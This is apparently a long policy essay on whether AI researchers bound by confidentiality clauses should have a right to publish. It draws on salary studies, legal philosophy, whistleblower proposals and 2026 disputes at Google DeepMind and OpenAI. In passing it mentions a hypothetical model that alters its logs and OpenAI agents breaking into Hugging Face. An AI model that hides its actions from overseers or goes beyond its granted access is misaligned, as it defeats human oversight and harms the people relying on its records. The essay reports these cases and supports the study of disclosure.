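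If publishing cost the company only $20,000, it would offer the freedom to publish without a law, since doing so would save it $50,000 in salary. The main economic argument made by defenders of freedom of contract is therefore that a compulsory right is either redundant or leaves the company and the researcher worse off in total. The argument holds as long as researchers know what they are giving up, companies compete for them, and the result affects nobody else.

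The complaint that researchers would keep money they were paid for confidentiality while breaking it is a good objection to a law that releases people from existing promises, because companies have already paid for those promises. It is weaker against a law that covers only new contracts. A company that knew it couldn't buy silence would stop paying for it, so new researchers would get lower salaries along with the right to publish.

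### Biologists with more than one job offer

It's hard to check whether jobs that let scientists publish pay less. Companies that allow publishing tend to attract better scientists, who earn more everywhere. A simple comparison of salaries therefore mixes the discount for publishing with the reward for talent, and the two can cancel out. Stern (2004) explained this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* and found a way around it.

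Imagine that Ruth had two offers when she was looking for her first job, one of $200,000 from a company that forbade publishing and one of $150,000 from a company that allowed it. Her classmate Ben, whom employers rated lower, got $150,000 from a company that forbade it. If Ruth takes the job that lets her publish, she and Ben earn the same, and anyone comparing them would conclude that publishing is free. Only her own two offers show that she gave up $50,000 for it, a discount of 25 percent. (The same $50,000 is a premium of 33 percent if one starts from the lower salary, so it matters which way round a figure is given.)

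Stern collected offers like these in 1998 and 1999 by surveying biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. He surveyed nearly all of them before they started work. After he excluded non-research jobs and people with only one offer, 66 candidates with 166 offers remained. When he compared offers across different people, jobs that allowed publication paid about 3 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When he compared offers made to the same person, the jobs that allowed publication paid roughly a quarter less.

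Stern's 1999 working paper gives the discount as 25 percent in its summary and, for the basic comparison, 27 percent in its text. The underlying estimate is −0.27 in the logarithm of salary, which converts to a discount of about 24 percent. The abstract of the 2004 journal version keeps the conclusion but gives no percentage.

The discount remained after Stern controlled for stock options, bonuses, promotion prospects and type of employer, so it is harder to dismiss as a side effect of universities paying badly. Without the academic jobs, though, it was somewhat smaller and only marginally significant. No adjustment can fix the small number of offers behind the estimate. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, and Stern had usable salary details for 123, so at most about a dozen can have come from employers that forbade it. The whole estimate depends on how those few compared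 with the same candidates' other offers. Stern himself advised caution because the sample was small. The direction of the effect is believable, but 25 percent is a rough figure.

Stern's estimate might even be too low as a measure of how much these biologists valued publishing. He describes two opposite effects on wages. Scientists who enjoy publishing will accept less pay, but companies that publish may also learn of outside discoveries earlier, become more productive and share some of the gains with their staff. His estimate is the net effect, after the second has offset part of the first.

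### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Roach and Sauermann (2011), in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. The difference between a person's answers is the extra pay that person would need to give up publishing. The jobs were hypothetical, and people don't always behave as they say they will, but the answers show the whole range of individual preferences, which Stern's average discount couldn't.

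The extra pay scientists wanted in exchange for giving up publishing varied widely. Some would give it up for nothing, and a few of those surveyed for *The Price of Silence* seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Scientists who valued publications mainly as a way to get better jobs wanted a smaller premium than those who valued them as a way to advance knowledge, perhaps because money is a better substitute for a career benefit than for a contribution to science.

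The finding seems to extend beyond life scientists. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates across science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price. Among those most likely to seek industrial research jobs, over a third would have given it up without being paid for it.

These results support the employer's side more than Stern's results do. If a third of likely recruits don't care about publishing, a compulsory right would give them something they don't want, and they could lose pay if the company passed the cost on to them. But the results also undermine the idea that researchers are always paid for their silence, because a company could recruit people who would have kept quiet anyway and pay them nothing extra for the promise.

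A company that hires only people who don't mind not publishing may get weaker researchers. In a working paper that also drew on 1,400 life scientists, Sauermann and Roach (2011) found that scientists of higher ability wanted more money to give up publishing. These scientists expected higher salaries than others even when they could publish, and forbidding publication widened the gap.

All these studies are old by the standards of AI, and most concern life scientists. Job offers to the biologists in Stern's survey averaged a little over $60,000. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for AI researchers, either by comparing offers made to the same person or by asking researchers how much they would want to be paid to keep their work confidential.

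### Pay and publishing at AI companies

There is a lot of information about how much AI researchers earn. According to Curi, competition between companies drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a reported offer from Meta to one researcher of $250 million over four years.

Most AI researchers earn far less than that. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US census data on their earnings up to 2021. In industry, the top 1 percent earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, adjusted to 2015 prices. Their counterparts at universities earned $392,000 in 2021. But from 2011 to 2021 the average man doing AI research in industry earned about $158,000 a year, and the average woman $113,000. Researchers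 at a few companies may have accepted a fortune in return for silence, but a law covering everyone in the field would also apply to many people who were never paid that much.

Even the highest pay doesn't show that a company has paid for silence. Meta might have offered the same $250 million and let the person publish freely, because it wanted their skills. To show that a company paid extra for silence, we would need two offers to the same person that differ in what they let that person publish. Such pairs will be rare if every frontier company asks for confidentiality.

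The closest thing to a measurement of what researchers are paid for not publishing comes from people who changed jobs. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing roughly 65 percent fewer papers and earning 63 percent more than the comparison group. The 63 percent can't be treated as payment for not publishing alone, because the move changed much else. These researchers also gave up benefits such as the chance of tenure, which would push the figure up, and gained access to far more computing power, which would push it down. Some presumably published less because their new work didn't lend itself to papers, not because anyone forbade it. Pay gaps may also partly reflect differences between the people who choose each kind of work. In *How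 much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016), the gap between academic and industrial pay shrank from 28 to 13 percent after accounting for those differences.

Rich companies can also offer both high pay and other attractions. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) examined how employers combine wages and benefits to recruit people with AI skills. Before generative AI arrived, large companies in the S&P 500 tended to offer high wages and good benefits together, while smaller ones more often used benefits as a partial substitute for pay. If freedom to publish works like other benefits, the best-paying AI company could also be the most open one, and a comparison between companies would show no pay discount for that freedom. Stern had the same problem in his study of biologists until he compared the offers each person had received.

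There is better evidence that AI companies use publishing to recruit researchers. OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish. A year later Apple, known for its secrecy, said that its AI researchers could publish too, and the press took this as an attempt to attract them. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed tested the idea on 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. Companies that were recruiting more AI staff published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. To test whether the demand for staff caused the publishing, he used differences in companies' exposure to AI, which should affect their demand for researchers without directly affecting what they publish. An earlier account of the research, *The Big Reveal* (2022), adds that the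 effect was particularly strong when companies wanted people with doctorates.

Researchers have a financial reason to want the freedom to publish, apart from any love of science. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university. A researcher who can't publish may therefore have less chance of getting a better job. More recently, companies have also competed for top researchers by letting them talk more freely, with perks such as the loose rules on posting online that Curi described.

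But Ahmed also found that companies balanced recruitment against leaks by publishing papers with less commercial value. They offer recruits permission to publish only the papers the company can spare, and Ruth's paper is not one of them. Stern's biologists were likewise choosing between employers that did or didn't permit publication. None of these studies estimated the monetary value of being able to publish after an employer has refused permission.

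That power could cost a company little when a researcher signs. Suppose Ruth thought there was a 2 percent chance each year of finding something she would badly want to publish against the company's wishes, and that she would then pay $500,000 to be free to do so. The right would be worth $10,000 a year to her, a very small share of what a frontier company pays. If she had thought about this and accepted the money, Epstein would say she made a fair bargain, and between her and the company that seems right.

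The evidence partly supports the employer, because many scientists will give up the freedom to publish for money and some will give it up for nothing. But the price may not reflect the interests of anyone outside the agreement. In the earlier example, publication is worth $50,000 to the researcher and costs the company $80,000. Neither figure includes the value to a customer of knowing that the model alters its logs. That value affects the price only if the researcher cares about the customer. Some do. Sauermann and Roach found in 2014 that people who wanted their publications to contribute to society asked for more money to give them up. But a company unwilling to pay that much can hire someone who will accept less.

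## The argument for a right that cannot be signed away

If a company can always hire researchers who will sell their silence cheaply, its customers won't learn what the researchers found, even if each researcher agreed freely. Supporters of a non-waivable right would therefore bar companies from buying silence about certain findings. That is a drastic restriction on contracts between adults, and the law has milder ways to protect Ruth's interest in publishing.

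### Three ways to protect a right

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) separated two decisions that people usually make together. When interests conflict, the state must decide who starts with the right, which they call an entitlement, and how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others can override it without the holder's consent by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. An inalienability rule forbids the sale even between a willing buyer and seller.

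Either Ruth or the company could start with the right to decide whether her results come out, so there are six possibilities.

| Rule | The company starts with the right to keep the results secret | Ruth starts with the right to publish them |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Ruth needs the company's consent, and a court will block her if she lacks it | The company must buy her silence at a price she accepts |
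| Liability | Ruth may publish if she pays for the company's loss, as a court measures it | The company may silence her if it pays a sum that a public body sets |
| Inalienability | The company can't let her publish even if it wants to | Ruth can publish even if she has promised not to |

The company wants the top-left arrangement, in which it can refuse permission to publish, whatever it is offered. If a judge denied it an injunction but awarded damages, only a liability rule would protect it. Ruth might not notice much difference, because she couldn't pay if the court put the loss at $20 million. Governments apply something like the bottom-left arrangement, odd as it looks, to classified information. A contractor can't make that information public just by consenting to its release. A waivable publication right is at the top right and a non-waivable one is at the bottom right.

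Calabresi and Melamed point out that most entitlements are protected by a mix of rules. A property rule protects a house against a private buyer, a liability rule applies when the government takes it for a road, and an inalienability rule applies while the owner is drunk. The law could divide Ruth's paper in the same way. The company might keep its veto over the training method, while Ruth would have a right to report the altered logs and could not sell that right.

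Their first reason for forbidding a sale is harm to third parties. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours are harmed. They could in theory pay the owner not to sell, but there are many of them and each would rather let the others pay. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount of the harm. But if the tax would be so high that no polluter would pay it, a ban gives the same result and the state doesn't have to work out the tax. Ruth's customers are worse off than the neighbours in that they don't know there is anything to pay for.

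A defender of contract can accept all this and still object that a ban makes sense only where silence clearly does more harm than good. That may be true of the altered logs, but probably not of the training method. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that any ban on a bargain makes some people richer, and that this may be the real motive behind arguments that sound more public-spirited. Their example is a ban on clauses in which buyers give up claims for defective products. It helps buyers who are later injured, at the expense of those who paid more for the product and were never injured. A non-waivable right would likewise help researchers who later want to defy a refusal, while colleagues who never use it might be paid less because of it.

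### Rights that people may not sell

The standard example of a right that cannot be sold is freedom from slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with people for their own good, but he thought the law should treat a contract to become a slave as void. He argued that the reason to respect people's choices is to protect their liberty, and that someone who agrees to become a slave gives up every later choice.

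Ruth's promise is like that contract only in that it may last for life and covers things she couldn't foresee. She can resign, work elsewhere and talk about almost anything else. Mill wrote that ordinary life continually requires people to accept particular limits on their freedom, and a promise of confidentiality is one of those. But he also thought his reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and doubted that any promises should be wholly irrevocable except those about money or things worth money. A promise to keep a training method secret fits that exception, because the method is worth money. A promise to keep quiet about her opinion of a safety statement fits it less clearly, though the company would answer that its reputation is worth a great deal.

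Mill's better-known principle is more useful to Ruth. It lets the state use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others" (quoted in Spector, 2006, *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*), and in Ruth's case those others are the customers. A defender of contract would reply that the model, not her silence, harms them, and that lawmakers could order the company to disclose the flaw and leave her contract alone. This is a good reply, because a disclosure law would inform customers without anyone breaking a promise. But the law would be hard to enforce, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has disclosed everything, and the people who can tell are mostly its employees.

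Margaret Jane Radin, a legal scholar, argued in *Market-Inalienability* (1987) that people should be free to give some things away but not to sell them, because treating them as goods with a price degrades something important about being a person. An expert's honest judgment about a danger might be one of those things. Ruth could then keep quiet if she liked, but the company couldn't buy her silence. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply to arguments of this kind that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money, and Ruth may keep quiet for free. She can end unpaid silence whenever she changes her mind, but that difference is an objection to binding promises and has little to do with payment.

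Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), looks instead for signs that a market is "noxious": its participants are badly informed or can't really choose for themselves, they are desperate, or the market does extreme harm to them or to society. Ruth isn't desperate, and she understood the clause, though she couldn't know what it would come to cover. So the case has to rest on harm to society, and Satz is especially concerned with markets that stop people from relating to one another as equals. A hidden software fault doesn't obviously do that, so her theory supports a publication right only weakly.

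Mill's argument about working hours fits researchers better. If all the workers in a trade would prefer a shorter day, but anyone who insists on it alone loses the job to someone who doesn't, a legal maximum serves "not to overrule the judgment of individuals" but "to give effect to that judgment" (Mill, quoted in Spector). Researchers may face the same difficulty. Each might want every frontier company to let staff publish safety findings, but an applicant who asks for such a term alone looks like someone who plans to use it.

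This argument depends on its claim about what researchers want. Sauermann and Roach found that over a third of the doctoral candidates most likely to go into industry would give up publishing for no extra pay. But they asked about publishing in general, and someone who finds writing papers tedious might still want to be able to report a dangerous flaw.

### Whether refusing to enforce a promise is paternalistic

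Epstein objected to courts and legislators rewriting people's bargains because they don't know enough about what those people want. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, has an answer that doesn't depend on knowing what anyone wants. On her definition, which Spector sets out, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's business, because they think their own is better. Whether an act is paternalistic therefore depends on its motive. A friend who won't buy you cigarettes because she doesn't want to contribute to your illness isn't acting paternalistically, since she is deciding only what she herself will do.

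A court can refuse to help the company for the same sort of reason. The company needs a judge to grant an injunction against Ruth, and the judge may refuse out of what Shiffrin calls "a self-regarding concern not to facilitate or assist harmful, exploitative, or immoral action". Ruth remains free to keep her promise. Shiffrin treats this concern as a constraint on the state's own conduct, so in her view it would hold even if enforcing every harsh bargain made the economy more efficient.

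Spector, who defends freedom of contract, thinks consent defeats this argument. If both sides agreed freely and knew what they were agreeing to, the terms ordinarily can't be unfair, and a judge who enforces them does nothing wrong. Like Epstein, he treats very harsh terms only as possible evidence that something went wrong in making the contract. He notes that Shiffrin could respond that people have some rights they can't give up, but he thinks such rights are rare and that forbidding people to part with what is theirs is hard to distinguish from paternalism.

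This reply seems right about Ruth. She was well paid, and it would be strange to call her exploited. But her consent settles the matter only for her, and the company's customers did not consent. Spector leaves room for this objection when he says that consent could clear the judge "in the absence of other moral objections". A judge can refuse to help a company hide a flaw from its customers without claiming to know Ruth's interests better than she does. Shiffrin's argument therefore works better for Ruth's promise than for an ordinary harsh bargain, provided the judge is refusing to assist a wrong to customers.

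This argument gives Ruth only limited protection, however. Shiffrin defends a court's refusal to act, and Spector notes that her reasoning can't justify a judge rewriting the terms. The company needs a court to stop Ruth from publishing or to collect damages from her, but it can dismiss her without one. A law that protected her job, and with it her unvested $3 million, would actively restrain the company, so it would need a different justification, such as preventing harm to others.

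### What advocates in AI ask for

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter to AI companies. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
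2. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected".
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

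The signatories conceded to employers that people who report a risk should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

Under the first principle, Ruth could publish her closing paragraph. The third would probably let her tell the public that the model alters its logs, unless the company could show that this fact is a trade secret. She could publish her measured rates only under the fourth, after the board and regulators had ignored her, and she could disclose the training method only if the warning made no sense without it. But the letter asked for voluntary commitments, so a company could refuse.

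Advocates of legislation want to remove that option. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that companies can neutralise a whistleblower law with broad non-disclosure agreements unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable. The main bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would make them unenforceable against people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support the bill but want it to penalise companies that merely impose silencing agreements, protect unpaid outside testers, and expressly name taking back equity as a form of retaliation. None of the three would give Ruth a general right to publish. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*,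 tell lawmakers that good protections needn't violate trade secrets.

The case against relying on companies' goodwill has grown stronger since then. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, attack a voluntary accord under which companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. They argue that a company policing itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest", noting that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only after Hugging Face had announced it. This is good evidence against leaving disclosure to the company, but it is less useful for choosing between a publication right and a law that compels companies to disclose.

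Even people who have lost their jobs in disputes over confidentiality have asked for less than a publication right. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked for OpenAI to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, support open discussion of safety, and set clear rules for how staff may work with outside organisations. They stressed that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

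The prominent demands are for a right to raise risks, and a right to publish research as such goes further than any of them. The difference matters most for findings that are important but not obviously dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that anonymous sources suggested to WIRED that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on the economic downsides of AI. A right to raise risks might not protect an economist who wanted to publish unwelcome figures about jobs, because the figures might not show a "substantial and specific" danger to anyone's safety.

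### What Brundage objected to

The same article mentions the earlier departure of Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leadership on its readiness for highly capable AI and left in October 2024. His own account is milder than the claim, sometimes made, that he quit over censorship. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, with so many people reviewing its outputs from different angles, that it was hard for him to publish on everything he thought important. He added that some publishing constraints in industry are reasonable, and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, "but for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted more independence and felt he had done much of what he set out to do, and he couldn't say which reason mattered most.

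Employers can fairly claim this as an example of the market working. Brundage disliked the terms, had other options and left. But he was objecting to restrictions that came from a company's concern for its image across many topics, and these go much further than protecting trade secrets. He also acknowledged that he would probably lose access to some information about the most advanced systems. Resigning would be worse for Ruth, because although she could write about other companies' models or criticise the industry in general, her confidentiality clause would still cover the paper she wanted to publish.

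### Positions in between

Someone who accepts Brundage's view that some constraints are reasonable could support several measures weaker than a full publication right. The most modest is to void non-disparagement clauses but uphold confidentiality. This would keep the protection that encourages investment and remove the one that protects only a company's reputation. A defender of contract might ask why a company can't pay for a good reputation as it pays for anything else. It can do so by advertising or making better models, but when it pays staff not to criticise it, outsiders can no longer tell whether employees are satisfied or have been silenced. However, voiding non-disparagement clauses would free only the closing paragraph of Ruth's paper.

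A time-limited review without a veto would do more. Security researchers commonly do something similar, giving a software maker a fixed period, often ninety days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Since a delay can't protect a lasting secret such as the training method, the company would also need the power to remove some passages. Letting the company settle disputes over those passages would restore its veto, while letting Ruth settle them would leave her free to reveal the method. The plan therefore needs an arbitrator who can read the draft in confidence and decide quickly, which makes it considerably more complicated than a deadline.

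The mildest proposal leaves the terms to negotiation but requires companies to publish them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes an existing campaign for part of this, in which the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, is lobbying companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Also publishing the confidentiality terms and the rules of publication review would let recruits compare employers before they sign. Defenders of freedom of contract have little reason to resist, because their own argument assumes that researchers know what they are giving up. Customers could also put less trust in a company's safety statements if it forbids its staff to contradict them. However, if every frontier company published the same restrictive terms, recruits and customers would have no better company to choose, and Ruth's customers would know that she wasn't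 allowed to speak but not what she had found.

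## How much bargaining power AI researchers have

Publishing the contract terms would help Ruth only if she could then get better ones. Employers assume she could, because a researcher whom several companies want to hire can ask for any change she cares about. They conclude that if her contract forbids publication, she must have preferred the money. Supporters of a publication right reply that researchers have much less power over these clauses than their salaries suggest, which would make their consent weak.

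Who is right depends on what bargaining power consists of. Part of it is Ruth's outside options, meaning what she would get elsewhere if the talks failed. She also has to know that the clause exists, what it covers and how the company applies it. Finally, she has to be able to negotiate that clause, which means finding someone at the company who has the authority to change it and would do so in return for a concession she is willing to make.

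High pay is good evidence that a researcher has outside options, since companies rarely pay millions to people nobody else wants. But it is almost no evidence that she can negotiate her confidentiality terms or understands them. Companies competing to hire her can all require the same confidentiality clause, and she can win a bigger equity grant without having read it.

### Why a well-paid recruit might not ask

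In the simple model of pay for silence, a clause stays in the contract only if keeping it is worth more to the company than removing it is worth to the researcher, and bargaining power shouldn't change that. Power only determines who gets most of the gain when the company drops a clause that isn't worth keeping.

But the model assumes that asking costs nothing. Suppose that the freedom to publish after a refusal is worth $10,000 a year to Ruth, and that the job pays $300,000 a year more than her next-best offer. If asking for that freedom makes the company 5 percentage points more likely to withdraw its offer, it costs her an average of $15,000 a year. She does better not to ask, even if the company would have agreed in return for $2,000.

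High pay can therefore weaken a researcher's bargaining position. The further the offer is above her next-best one, the more she risks by raising an awkward subject such as publication rights. If a rival had matched the offer, she would have risked nothing by asking.

A company has reasons to react badly when a researcher asks for special publication rights. It may suspect that she already plans to use them, and it has to consider the colleagues who will want the same terms. If it agreed, it would also have to apply different secrecy rules to people who work on the same model.

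Employers can reply that standard terms don't show weak consent. In a 1979 article, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that buyers who compare contracts can protect the ones who don't. A company that can't tell which recruits will compare terms has to offer decent terms to everyone or lose the careful ones, but this protects the others only if enough recruits compare.

### What people do with a restrictive clause

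The best evidence comes from noncompete agreements, which forbid people to work for a competitor for some time after they leave a job. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed 11,505 members of the US labour force in 2014 and found that nearly one in five had a noncompete at the time. Only about 10 percent of those had negotiated over it, and about a third had first seen it after accepting the job.

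The employees who didn't negotiate gave reasons that support both sides. About half thought the terms were reasonable, which supports the case for freedom of contract. About two in five assumed that they couldn't negotiate. People who learned of the noncompete before accepting the job earned more and were more satisfied than people without one, while people who learned of it afterwards had no such advantage. The survey can't show that early notice caused the difference, since better employers may be more open about their terms, but the results fit the idea that people can get paid for a restriction if they know about it before accepting the job.

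Skilled technical workers also tend to get noncompete requests late. For *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), Matt Marx surveyed 1,029 engineers and interviewed people who worked in speech recognition. Nearly 70 percent of the engineers who had been asked to sign a noncompete said the request came after they had accepted the offer, and about half said it came on or after their first day. By then they had usually turned down other jobs. Marx concluded that companies wait until a recruit's bargaining position has weakened.

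A noncompete is also more conspicuous than a confidentiality clause because it threatens a person's next job, while a confidentiality clause matters only to someone who finds something worth disclosing. So researchers probably negotiate over confidentiality even less often. But the best-paid AI researchers can hire lawyers and negotiate individually, which most people in these surveys did not do. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of frontier AI companies. Given these figures, it is hard to assume that people negotiated before signing, but they don't show how many researchers would have refused if they had read more carefully.

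### What elite researchers have won

Some AI researchers have power that few employees anywhere have. Curi describes a small group whose members challenge executives in public and have helped change company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Staff said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent-auditing bill in California.

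Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared for their careers. More than 1,000 employees across the industry also signed a petition on "pacing the frontier", and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their best researchers.

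It isn't clear how much of the change the researchers caused. OpenAI attributed its policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and a run of safety incidents. Still, the evidence suggests that the best-known researchers have some power.

Their influence hasn't given them a contractual right to publish, though. A company that lets researchers post freely online can withdraw that permission or interpret it more narrowly. A researcher can be important enough to change a president's donations and still need an officer's consent to release a table of test results. Only a few people have this kind of influence, and someone like Ruth may not be one of them.

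### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London as a research engineer in May 2023. She told Breese that at the time she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel's public bodies. After she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her colleagues about it, and a senior manager turned down her request to discuss it in a team meeting. She also posted news articles in internal channels, but those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

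Liguori resigned on 20 October 2026 and spoke to reporters despite having signed the lifetime non-disparagement clause. She said she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different". The difference matters for bargaining power because a good outside offer replaces the salary a person loses on dismissal, but doesn't pay damages or the cost of defending a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in the world.

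IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work that October, leading colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts for the clause. Researchers who had to check whether they had made a lifelong promise probably hadn't bargained over it. Many had signed it as a condition of getting the job, so perhaps their only choice was to accept the clause or turn down the job.

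Wilkins reported that dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared the clause to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. Staff petitioned their bosses to remove the clause. In early November, within three weeks of Liguori's resignation, Google said it would not enforce the clause against former employees and was dropping it from new contracts.

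The protest shows that employees acting together, with help from the press, can get something that hardly any of them would have got alone. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff explained why. Employees share many working conditions, so each would rather someone else took the trouble and risk of improving them. A non-disparagement clause in a standard contract is one of these shared conditions, so the first person to object to it takes all the risk of seeking a change that would also benefit everyone else.

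Google gave up fairly little. It left existing contracts unchanged and gave its UK staff only a statement about enforcement, which a later management might try to retract. It made no similar promise to people who still work there. The A.V. Club noted that the clause might not have been enforceable anyway, in which case, one employee said, its purpose was to intimidate people. The confidentiality clause also stayed, and someone in Ruth's position could benefit from the change only by resigning and losing her unvested $3 million.

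Employees got nothing comparable when they asked for something that would have cost Google more. In spring 2026, more than 600 of them signed an open letter against a contract allowing the Pentagon to use Google's AI, but Google signed the contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, according to Fortune (2026). *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a researcher who resigned over the deal, describes a proposal the researcher sent directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who had not acted on it by the time Google signed.

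Google employees have won a dispute of this kind before. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google abandoned the project, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports. But Maven was a small contract for a company of Google's size. By 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar Pentagon terms, so a researcher who left Google in protest had fewer places to go. Only Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".

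DeepMind staff have since tried to form a union. Fortune (2026) reported that 98 percent backed the bid in a vote of Communication Workers Union members there, not of all staff. Their main aim was to end military use of Google's AI. Even if the bid succeeds, British law on compulsory recognition only obliges an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree separately to negotiate over confidentiality.

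### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October 2026, although they were the kind of researchers who are supposed to have bargaining power. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies misbehaviour in AI models.

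OpenAI first said that the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it added that they had broken "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

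The researchers give a different account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that the company brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it but they hadn't. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The article also reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to contact with METR.

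The main factual disagreement is over how clear the rules were. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went. Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had checked with his managers while working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. All three denied leaking information about the design of OpenAI's models to the press, and they said nobody had ever asked them about another allegation, involving a memo to the board.

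Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can follow a team's working habits and still break a written policy. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, particularly since Bloomberg reported that some of the disclosed information concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether the disclosure was dangerous, trivial or part of the job.

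Later reporting gave OpenAI's side some support. Its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. The chats were on Signal, a messaging app OpenAI regarded as unapproved, though it said using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what its staff have shared, so a company could reasonably object to them. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, so they don't prove that anyone had something to hide.

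The researchers seem to have had little help from the law. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote that Californian law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private outsiders such as a safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on the dismissals until more facts came out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him and agrees that the three researchers probably wouldn't qualify as whistleblowers.

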